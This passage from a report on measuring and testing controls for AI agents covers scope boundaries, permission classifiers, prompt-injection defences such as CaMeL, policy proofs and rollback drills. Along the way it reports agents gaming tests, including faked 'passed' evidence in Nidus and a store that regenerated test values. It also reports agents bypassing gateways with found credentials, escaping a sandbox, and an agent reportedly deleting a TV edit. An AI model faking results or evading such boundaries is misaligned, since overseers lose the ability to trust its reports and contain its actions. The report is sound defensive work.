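Waiting is worth $61 more than deleting today. If no news would arrive during the month, deleting at the end of it would be worth only $90 − $80 = $10, so the chance to learn adds $71. An operator can get much the same benefit by replacing permanent deletion with a recycle bin that empties after a month, provided someone finds out what was in the bin before it empties. Railway partly did this with its 48-hour delay.

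The main objection to favouring reversible choices is that waiting can be irreversible too. If an agent finds customer records on a public web page and leaves the page up while it asks for permission, the operator can still take the page down later. But strangers may copy the records in the meantime, and nobody can take those copies back. Option value supports waiting only if the useful information will arrive in time and the delay doesn't close off something more important. An agent that always chooses the reversible action ignores both conditions.

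### Penalties on side effects

Instead of forbidding actions, an operator or developer can make the agent count their side effects as a cost. The agent then maximises

M(a) − λ · I(a),

where I(a) measures the side effects of action a, and λ is the weight they carry. Suppose that in the support example the two permitted ways of working have no side effects, correcting bills has an impact of 5, and closing tickets unanswered has an impact of 40. These figures are illustrative, like the scores. With λ = 0.5, correcting bills scores 90 − 2.5 = 87.5 and closing tickets unanswered scores 100 − 20 = 80. The agent corrects bills, and the company gets the full 85 without having had to list any forbidden action.

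The weight λ has to be between about 0.29 and 4. If it is lower, the agent goes back to closing tickets unanswered. If it is higher, the penalty outweighs the benefit of even correcting bills, and the agent only checks accounts, as it would under the narrow scope.

Researchers have mostly studied such penalties as a way of training agents. Miclchen describes a test from DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) in which an agent has to move a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a longer route that leaves the box movable. An agent scored only on speed does better by using the corner. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind later developed penalties based on which states an agent can still reach. According to miclchen, they found that the simplest such penalty reaches its maximum after the first irreversible action, so the agent has no further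 reason to be careful. Their alternative, relative reachability, adds up how much harder each state has become to reach than it would have been under some baseline, such as the agent doing nothing. This penalty can keep growing with each new loss.

The main objection is that somebody has to define I, and that definition can be wrong in the same way as the score. If the company's system gives closing a ticket an impact of only 5, because anyone can reopen it with a click, closing tickets unanswered beats correcting bills at every value of λ. The measure also needs a baseline. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it may resist changes that other people make. If it compares the world with what would have happened without it, it has to predict that, which is hard in a company where many people and programs change the same records.

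An agent will also accept a penalty if the action's score is high enough. At λ = 0.5, an action with an impact of 40 becomes the agent's first choice once its measured score exceeds 107.5, whereas a boundary against that action blocks it at any score. Parkinson and colleagues' elastic least privilege uses both methods. The agent pays for each extra permission but can't borrow beyond its owner's limit.

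## What the controls have cost in experiments and in use

Researchers and developers have measured four drawbacks of these controls. An agent may fail tasks it would otherwise have completed. A boundary may block harmless actions that a task needed (false denials). Writing policies and answering prompts takes people's attention. The controls also use computing time, often counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

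Avoiding one drawback of a control can create another. If the agent finds another route after a false denial, no task is lost, but the agent uses more tokens. Sending doubtful actions to a person replaces false denials with interruptions, and sending them to a second AI model replaces the interruptions with extra computing. A study that measures only one of these four drawbacks can therefore understate a control's overall burden.

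### Tasks lost to a restriction

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that restricts what can influence an agent's plan. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and web pages. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call. An email can therefore supply a value, such as a date, but can't add a step to the program.

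On the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, agents completed 77% with CaMeL and 84% with no defence. Some tasks fail because the first model has to plan before any model has read the data, so it can't write a program for a request like "do what Alice's email asks". Progent handles such requests by widening its policy partway through. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as agents with no defence.

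*SkillScope* compares two ways of applying the same restriction to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. One skill in the study records and charts a user's work sessions, but also sends the report to an outside recipient on Telegram. SkillScope looks for actions that the user's request doesn't authorise or require. To test whether a task needs an action, it runs the task with and without the action, and a language model (GPT-5.1) judges whether the result still satisfies the request.

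The researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. Half contained excessive actions, and SkillScope identified 95 of those 100. They then restricted the 95 skills in two ways and ran 249 legitimate tasks. One method deleted the excessive actions, and the other kept them but added a condition that the agent should use each one only when the request calls for it.

| Result on 249 tasks | Actions deleted | Actions kept under a condition |
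|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 144 (58%) | 249 (100%) |
| Output equivalent to the original | 130 (52%) | 236 (95%) |
| Main steps equivalent to the original | 112 (45%) | 232 (93%) |

Deleting actions lost so many tasks because some requests needed them. Deleting the step that sends a report doesn't affect a user who wants a local summary, but it leaves the agent unable to send the report when a user asks. With conditions, the remaining differences arose partly because some agents became more cautious.

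The conditions saved every task but did not stop every excessive action. SkillScope writes them into the skill's instructions, so, like Lemkin's freeze, they work only if the agent follows them. Agents still took excessive actions in 54 of the original 472 combinations of action and task, sometimes because they missed the condition in the surrounding text.

Strictly enforcing SkillScope's judgements would also have caused false denials, because it flagged 33 (14%) of the 230 combinations that human labelers had not marked as excessive. The analysis used about 47,000 tokens per skill, but a marketplace would run it only once for each version. The study did not measure human attention.

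### When showing fewer tools helps

Restricting an agent can also help it complete more tasks. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested a filter that shows the agent only the tool it needs next. Each tool has a short description of the information it requires and produces. The filter uses these descriptions to find the shortest sequence of tools that leads from what the agent already has to what the user wants, then shows the agent the first tool in that sequence.

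Suppose a user wants to move a dentist appointment to 4 PM. The agent needs the appointment's identifier, so the filter first shows only the tool for searching events. Once the agent has the identifier, the filter shows only the tool for updating an event. The tools for creating and deleting events never appear.

The researchers tested Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 on 102 calendar, email and file tasks, using 100 tools. The table averages 408 runs for each method.

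| Tools the agent could see | Tools per step | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| The 5 that best matched the task's wording | 5 | 61% | 4,407 |
| The 10 that best matched the task's wording | 10 | 72% | 5,039 |
| Every tool whose required inputs were available | 5.7 | 65% | 4,354 |
| Every tool in the shortest sequence | 1.9 | 99% | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool in the shortest sequence | 1 | 99% | 2,405 |

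A short list of tools is not enough on its own, because selecting tools by matching words can leave out one the task needs. Showing every tool whose inputs are available keeps the right one but includes others that don't help. A run also failed if the agent chose a tool for which the benchmark had no prepared response, though a real agent could often correct that mistake.

Two of the four models completed more tasks with the filter than when shown all tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 48% to 94%, and Nova 2 Pro Preview from 83% to 100%. The other two completed every task either way, but with the filter they no longer chose wrong tools and used fewer tokens. Current models are stronger than these four and would probably improve little in completion rate on such simple tasks.

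The filter also starts with most of the answer, because Babu and Iyer wrote the tool descriptions, gave the filter each task's goal in the same terms, and designed one correct sequence per task. Their results are better evidence that irrelevant tools confuse weaker models than that boundaries cause no loss of value. They acknowledge that open-ended work may have no single goal for a filter to search for.

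*GIST-CMTF* (2026) tests a version of the filter that has to infer the goal. With 32 tools, seven models completed between 89% and 100% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all of them. The average task took 1,186 tokens, compared with 4,152 when the agent saw every tool. This version sometimes seeks clarification, which presumably takes some of the user's attention, and the token count doesn't measure that.

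The same two researchers measured false denials in a further version, which hides a risky tool until a trusted step has authorised it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, define the over-block rate as the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the filter never shows a tool they need. The filter chooses the sequence with the lowest value of

number of steps + λ × total risk,

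where λ sets how much risk counts, and a high-risk tool, such as one that transfers money, has a risk of 4. With λ = 2, the over-block rate was zero and a simple scripted agent completed all 182 tasks. With λ = 0.5, the over-block rate was 50% and the agent completed 89% of the tasks.

Giving risk less weight caused more false denials. The filter chooses the route with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the risk. Suppose a task has a one-step shortcut that uses a tool with a risk of 4, and a four-step safe route with a risk of 0. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe route scores 4. The filter chooses the shortcut but then withholds the tool because it isn't authorised, so the agent is stuck. With λ = 2, the shortcut scores 9 and the filter chooses the safe route. The false denials came from a mismatch between the part that chose the route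 and the part that checked authorisation.

In a test with seven language models and 80 tasks, every model completed all the tasks that required authorisation. The extra confirmation steps raised average token use by 17%, from 2,101 to 2,456.

### What prompts cost in attention

Most of the available figures from everyday use come from Anthropic. They are self-reported and concern a product it sells, Claude Code.

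Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). This figure doesn't show how much time people saved or whether the agent completed more work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing high-maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability.

Reviewing permission prompts may achieve little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users now approve 97% of them, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are more willing to refuse when the question seems to matter more.

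Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the earlier billing example, approval without an undo was worthwhile only if the reviewer caught at least 78% of errors. The testers were not working on their own projects, so the owner of a live database might well be more careful. Still, an operator can't assume that someone who clicks "approve" has checked the action.

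Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the control, so a boundary that interrupts too often may end up protecting nothing. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Writing detailed rules also takes time. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health says it was tedious to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, and that Claude Code still rejected commands that chained several together.

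### Automatic approval and its errors

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions. File reading and edits inside the project skip the classifier. For other actions, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. A slower second stage examines only the actions the first stage flagged.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions the classifier allowed from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, a 95% confidence interval for that 17% is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger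 but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

False denials add up over a long job. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one false denial in 200 checked actions is

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 0.55.

Most of these refusals should lose little work. The classifier returns the reason for the refusal, and the agent usually finds another approach, so Anthropic puts the loss at a single retry. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running unattended, it ends the process instead, and the rest of the task is lost. The same error rate can therefore lose more work in the long, unattended jobs that auto mode is meant to allow.

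Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't separate correct refusals from false ones. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. But people chose whether to use auto mode, so its users may already have been more active, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more value.

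The classifier uses extra tokens on each call it checks, though Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for them in August 2026.

The figures for OpenAI's Codex come from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers planted malicious instructions in web pages and other material that the agents read. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer and in 19.03% with full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results. The test measured only security, not how much legitimate work the reviewer blocks or how often it spares users an approval prompt.

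### Autoresearch and the cost of a fixed file

Autoresearch, a 2026 project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a working example of the cap on optimisation. An agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small language model and keeps the changes that improve the result. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), which describes the repository as of 28 March 2026, the project has three important files:

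- `train.py` contains the model and its training code, and is the only file the agent edits.
- `prepare.py` downloads the data and trains the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It stays fixed so that experiments remain comparable.
- `program.md` contains the human's instructions to the agent.

The agent also can't install packages or change the evaluation (techntrek, 2026). Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and then measures its validation bits per byte, roughly the number of bits it needs to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on, so a lower score is better. The agent saves each experiment as a Git commit and reverts it if the score didn't improve, according to the codebase guide *Autoresearch*. Verdent describes another rule in the instructions: a tiny gain isn't worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity.

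In one run that Garry's List describes, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments. The other 68 took about five hours and 40 minutes of training. Most of that time was needed for the search rather than lost to rollback, because the agent had to try each change to find out whether it helped.

The agent judges each change by the score after five minutes of training. Garry's List calls every rejected change "correctly discarded", which is true only by that measure. One change the agent kept halved the amount of text processed per training step, which fits more steps into the time limit. The agent would revert a change that slows early learning but produces a better model after a day of training. If it tests each change only once, random variation could also lead it to reject a small improvement.

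The fixed file, `prepare.py`, limits the agent in a different way. According to Verdent, it handles both the data and the evaluation, so the restriction rules out a potentially useful kind of change along with a dangerous one. The agent isn't allowed to clean the training data, even if that is the best available improvement. But if it could edit the evaluation, it might lower its score without improving the model, much like the support agent that closed tickets unanswered. The restriction is written in `program.md`, so it is only an instruction unless the operator separately makes `prepare.py` read-only.

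No published study appears to have varied which files the agent could edit, so nobody knows how much value is lost by restricting this. A researcher could move the evaluation to a separate, locked program and compare agents that may edit only `train.py` with agents that may also edit the data preparation. Every agent would get the same number of five-minute experiments, and the locked program would score the final models on text that no agent had seen. At about 100 experiments a night, five runs of each version would take only ten nights on one graphics processor.

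### Work that nobody thought to permit

Most benchmarks have a similar gap because their designers write tasks that an agent can solve with the tools provided. Babu and Iyer designed a correct sequence of tools for every task. SkillScope generated its tasks from workflows already present in each skill. In Iyer and Babu's tests, the agent could eventually get authorisation for every risky tool that a task required. Such tests can measure how often a boundary blocks expected work, but they miss valuable work that nobody thought to permit, because no task includes it.

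Figures from everyday use have the same gap. A false-denial rate covers only actions the agent attempted, so it misses actions the agent had no tool for and tasks users never assigned. The person in the earlier example who gave an agent read-only access to email may never see a refusal but still loses an hour a day.

Irreversible actions are a small share of tool calls, but forbidding them could still lose a lot of value. Anthropic estimated in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that only 0.8% of tool calls through its public API appeared irreversible, a self-reported figure that relies on Claude's own classification of the calls. The figure probably understates how often irreversible actions would be useful, because operators who fear them already withhold the tools for them. A small share of actions can also account for most of the value. If an agent makes 99 calls to prepare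 a customer's quotation and one to send it, blocking the last call makes the other 99 nearly worthless.

An experiment could measure some of this missing value by choosing the tasks before anyone considers the permissions:

1. Researchers ask a company's employees what work they would like done, without telling them which tools the agent has. They also include open-ended assignments, such as improving a particular service.
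2. They build an isolated copy of the company's systems, with simulated customers and payments, so that mistakes do no real harm.
3. The same agent attempts every task several times under the company's current boundary and several times under a much wider one.
4. Reviewers who don't know which boundary applied estimate the value of each result and subtract any damage.
5. Where the wider boundary produced a better result, the researchers rerun the task without the actions that the current boundary forbids. If the extra value disappears, the task needed at least one of those actions.

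For task i, let W_i be the average value under the wide boundary and N_i the average value under the current one. Over n tasks, the current boundary's net cost per task is

(1/n) Σ (W_i − N_i).

A negative result means the current boundary protects more value than it loses. Suppose that in 300 tasks, the wide boundary adds $400 in each of 15 tasks and causes $1,500 of damage in each of three others. The net cost of the current boundary is then ($6,000 − $4,500) / 300 = $5 per task. If rollback could repair two of the three damaging results at negligible cost, the net cost would rise to $15 per task. The researchers should also report the gains and the damage separately, because the net cost could be near zero even when both are large.

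This experiment would measure lost work better than it would measure rare disasters. Even if 300 tasks caused no serious damage, the true damage rate could still be as high as about 1% by the 3/n rule, which could be unacceptable if one mistake can destroy a company's database. Simulated customers may also react differently from real ones, so the value of actions such as sending messages would be especially uncertain.

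## Checking that the controls work

An operator who depends on a boundary and a rollback is depending on two claims. The first is that no effect occurs outside the scope, so every action that changes anything belongs to A_S. The second is that an abort restores everything it should. If R is the list of resources that rollback should cover, then for every resource r in R, and wherever in the job the failure happens,

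r_after_abort = r_before.

Successful runs cannot prove that a scope boundary or rollback works in every possible case, though one failure shows that it doesn't. Software can check a scope boundary's rules against every possible request at once. Rollback depends on how real files, databases and services behave, so operators mostly have to test it.

### Searching for a forbidden request

To check a policy, an operator writes it as one logical formula, writes the requests that must never succeed as another, and uses a solver to look for a request that satisfies both. Progent uses the same type of solver to compare policies.

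Suppose the operator of the booking application lets an agent update the "sessions" table but wants nothing in production to change. A request q has an operation, an environment, a table and a number of rows.

```
allowed(q)     operation = update  and  table = "sessions"  and  rows ≤ 50
forbidden(q)   environment = production  and  operation ≠ read
```

The solver searches for a q that meets all of these conditions and finds an update to one row of "sessions" in production. The rule allows it because the operator forgot to specify the environment. Tests on the staging server would not have revealed this mistake. Once the operator adds "environment = staging", a request would have to be in both staging and production to meet the conditions, so the solver reports that none exists. This result holds for every table and any number of rows.

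Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from AWS, makes this kind of analysis practical. It allows a request that satisfies at least one "permit" policy and no "forbid" policy. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five analyses that AWS runs in a production service. One of them checks whether there is any request that two policy sets both allow. An operator can use it to run the check in the example by writing a second policy set that allows the forbidden requests. On eight sample applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found redundant or overshadowed rules in three of the applications.

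The analysis is reliable only if the translation from policy to formula is correct. Torlak proved that it is, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The proofs guarantee that if the analysis finds no such request, none exists, and that if it returns one, the policy allows it. They are 21,747 lines long, for a program of 2,239 lines. They assume that the solver is correct and that the data about users and resources is consistent (for example, that no category contains itself). AWS's production service is a rewrite in another language, and its engineers check that it matches the Lean version by daily tests on random inputs, not by proof.

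The same method can find false denials. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a photo-sharing application lets people view their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits this rule into three simpler ones, including one that forbids access to private photos. The tool shows that the new rules, though they look equivalent, are less permissive because owners can no longer open their own private photos. The developer can fix this before it affects users.

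Operators can now apply Cedar to agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools and checks each request against the policies. It blocks every request by default. An operator can also describe a rule in English and have software draft the policy. AWS uses automated reasoning to flag drafts that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The operator still has to check that the draft matches what they meant.

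### What a policy proof leaves out

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two gaps that even a formal proof leaves open. Written requirements may omit something people want, and the proof's model of the environment may differ from the real one. In one example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but only because the test values were predictable and the program could regenerate them instead of storing them. Nobody had written down the requirement that a store must keep the values its users supply.

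A scope policy can fail to block a harmful action that nobody listed as forbidden, and an agent can also bypass the policy. The AgentCore gateway, for example, checks only the tool traffic that AWS routes through it. If an agent finds a token in a file and contacts the hosting company directly, as the PocketOS agent did, its request may never pass through the gateway.

Labels can also be wrong. If somebody labels the production database "staging", the corrected rule in the example lets the agent change it, even though the proof is still valid. A policy may also assume that a sandbox will contain the agent when it won't. Krentsel and colleagues cite the agents that escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised production infrastructure.

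An operator can look for these gaps by attempting forbidden actions. In an isolated copy of the system, a tester places a dummy record in the copy's "production" database and tries to change it by every route the agent has, including the approved tool, a script, and a direct network request with each credential the agent can read. The tester should then compare the database's own log with the gateway's log. Any change recorded only in the database's log bypassed the boundary.

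### Finding gaps by removing things

Nidus (Gorinevski, 2026) is a system for building software with AI coding agents. It keeps a project's requirements, design and test evidence in a single record, and checks every proposed change against its rules before saving it. To test the rules, Gorinevski tried to remove 49 elements they should protect, one by one in a sandbox copy, and noted whether a rule blocked each removal.

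| Element | Removals tried | Removals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Links from requirements to the design | 11 | 11 |
| Components | 6 | 6 |
| Design elements | 6 | 6 |
| Requirements | 11 | 9 |
| Connectors (data flows between components) | 5 | 0 |
| The rules themselves | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 32 |

The list of 17 removals that went through is more useful than the 65% total, because each is something to fix or explain. No rule protected the connectors, so Gorinevski had one added. The ten rules could be removed because the sandbox copy lacked a setting that makes rules permanent in the live system. Without those ten, the score would be 32 out of 39, or 82%. The copy's weaker settings caused a false alarm here, but settings stricter than the live system's could have hidden a real gap.

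An operator could test a scope boundary in the same way, by listing forbidden actions and trying each one. This method finds only the kinds of damage that somebody thinks to try. Gorinevski removed single elements, so the test couldn't reveal whether an agent might make an element wrong without removing it, or cause harm through two changes that are each acceptable on their own. All the deployments were also within one organisation.

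During development, an agent in Nidus submitted evidence marked "passed" for features it had never tested. Nidus now runs the tests itself and records the result in the same step, so an agent can't write its own evidence. It can also apply a proposed rule to earlier versions of the project and flag the rule as too strict if it would have rejected them. This is an easy way to look for false denials before a rule takes effect, although it covers only work already done.

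### Making a job fail on purpose

To test a rollback, an operator can make a job fail deliberately in an isolated copy of the system, with simulated versions of any outside services:

1. List every resource that the rollback should restore, and record its state. This includes files, database rows, running programs, settings and permissions.
2. Run the job and force a failure at a chosen point.
3. Abort the job with the mechanism used in live operation.
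4. Have a program other than the agent compare every resource with the record, including resources the job had no reason to touch.
5. Start again with the failure at the next point, and continue until every point has been covered.

Each step of the job needs at least three test runs, one each with a failure before the action, after the action but before the reply arrives, and during the undo. A job with eight steps therefore needs at least 24 runs.

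Testers can easily overlook failures that occur after an action takes effect but before the harness receives confirmation. Suppose an agent updates 50 rows and the connection drops before the database confirms the update. If the harness registers an undo routine only after confirmation, aborting the job will not reverse the update, and a before-and-after comparison will show 50 changed rows. A test that stops the job only between completed steps would miss this fault.

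Some differences are harmless, such as new timestamps and log entries. The operator should list these before the test, because an awkward difference is tempting to explain away afterwards. Other records must survive the abort, especially those of payments already made. It also helps to have a second program write to the same resources during the job, to check that the rollback doesn't erase other people's work. A clean result is direct evidence that the undo is exact, as STRATUS's guarantee assumes.

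### Exact checking of restores and merges

A restore can pass this comparison and still lead to a mistake. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, the school approves one purchase, and the agent authorises payment to supplier R. The agent then restores the checkpoint to consider supplier L. The workspace is exactly as it was at the checkpoint, so it contains no record of the approval or the payment. The agent may request approval again, or pay L as well.

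Zheng and colleagues' checker decides whether an operation is safe before it takes effect. It covers saving and restoring checkpoints, forking a job into alternative branches, and merging branches. It works from a record that the agent can't alter, which contains the task's structure and required results, which calls refer to the same action, what the system has already authorised, and which rules are in force. They prove that a checker missing any one of these four parts would give wrong answers in some cases.

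For a fork, restore or merge, the checker does the following:

1. It lists every order in which the changed job could finish. It marks each call as a new authorisation or as a reuse of an earlier one, so a restored request for the school's approval reuses the approval already given.
2. It removes the orders that violate the policy.
3. It removes any order that could, partway through, leave a required result with no permitted way to finish. It repeats this step until nothing more needs removing, because each removal can affect another result.
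4. If no order remains, it rejects the operation and returns a proof that no set of rules could make it safe. Otherwise it accepts the operation and returns all the remaining orders.

Another of their examples shows why the third step is necessary. A release process must support both a normal release, where approval comes before deployment, and an emergency release, where a report follows deployment. The policy permits "approve, deploy" and "deploy, report" but not "deploy, approve". Each release is safe alone, but if the agent deploys first, the normal release can finish only in the forbidden order, so the checker removes "deploy, report". The emergency release then has no permitted order left, so the checker also removes "approve, deploy" and rejects the combined process.

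When the checker accepts an operation, it returns the largest safe set of orders, so it forbids no more than safety requires within its model. It can also reject a change that only narrows the job. For example, if the school requires both suppliers to remain available, the agent can't drop one unless the school authorises it.

These guarantees hold even if the agent is entirely untrustworthy, but they depend on strong assumptions. Every tool call must go through a trusted runtime, the program that carries out the agent's calls, and the record must be impossible to forge. Somebody must correctly register the possible calls, including which of them amount to the same action, and outside services must reliably report what they completed. The checker doesn't establish that the files came back intact, so an operator would still need the forced-failure test.

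Zheng and colleagues proved the core of the method for finite cases in Lean and the more general results by hand. The checker passed all 19 of their tests and took at most 53 milliseconds on accepted jobs with up to 128 possible results. Jobs whose calls can happen in any order could take far longer, because six such calls have 720 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. It is also unclear how much work it would take to register a real company's workflows in the necessary detail.

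### What a clean record proves

Suppose a control has worked in all of n independent trials. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate, which the 3/n rule approximates, is the rate p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If a control passes all 500 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%. An agent that takes 1,000 such actions a month could still have up to about six failures a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one failure in 500 would raise it to just under 1%.

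Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how much a failure costs. It is slightly too high for the earlier billing example without an undo, where the limit was about 0.5%. An undo that works 95% of the time allowed a higher limit, but it takes about 60 successful undos in a row to support that rate.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble live use. Repeating one scenario 100 times on software that always behaves the same way is closer to one trial than to 100. Atomix's result of zero invalid emails in 500 came from five situations, so it is weak evidence about any other. Attackers also choose situations deliberately, and may look for one that nobody tested.

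Evidence also goes out of date. Krentsel and colleagues describe a program that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. A new model, tool or credential could similarly make 500 old trials a poor guide to the next one.

### Restore drills and separate backups

In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. One source put the loss at several hundred days of work.

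The agent's reported role is unconfirmed, and TV4 denies it. In The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, rejects the idea that an AI agent acted on its own and says the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff, the production company. After an investigation, TV4 announced that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". The accounts could partly overlap, since giving an agent access to the server would be a human decision, but nobody has published evidence to settle the matter.

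Whoever deleted the files, the backup of the edit failed when the editors needed it. They can cut the season again because the raw footage survived. How the backup failed isn't public, but a backup program can report success every night while copying the wrong folder or producing files that nobody can open.

In a restore drill, somebody restores the backup to a separate machine and tries to use it, which can reveal a broken backup before an emergency. For a television edit, they open the project and play an episode to the end. For a database, they check the number of rows and the date of the newest one, then run the application on the copy. The people who would handle a real emergency should do the drill, so that they discover any missing password, and they should time it. With monthly drills, a backup can be broken for up to a month before anyone notices. Restoring a whole season may be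 too expensive to do often, but a production company could restore one episode a week.

A drill doesn't protect the backup from deletion, so there should be at least one backup that the agent can't reach with any credential it might find, like Railway's offsite copy in the PocketOS case. The forbidden-action test can check this too, by including attempts to delete a dummy backup with each of those credentials.

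### Evidence to demand before widening the scope

Suppose the operator of the booking application wants to let the agent update up to 50 rows at a time in the production table "sessions". Before agreeing, the operator should ask for:

- **The exact change in permissions.** A solver should look for a request that the new policy allows, the old one refused, and the operator did not intend to add. It should find none.
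- **Failed attempts to get around the boundary.** Testers should have tried other production tables, larger updates and every credential within the agent's reach, and the database's own log should show no change.
- **The results of forced failures.** These should cover every step of the new kind of job and list each resource compared and each difference found.
- **A recent, timed restore.** It should come from a backup that the agent can't reach, and the time it took should be one the business can tolerate.
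- **The number and variety of trials.** The upper bound on the error rate should be below the break-even rate for this class of actions, with any failures included.
- **The cost of the current boundary.** A record of useful updates that the agent couldn't make shows whether the wider scope is worth having at all.

Someone other than the agent should produce this evidence, and the operator should repeat the affected tests whenever the model, its tools, the policy or the database structure changes. If the forced-failure tests went well but there have been only 50 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 6%. The operator could then start by letting the agent change one row at a time, with a person's approval, and raise the limit as the record grows.
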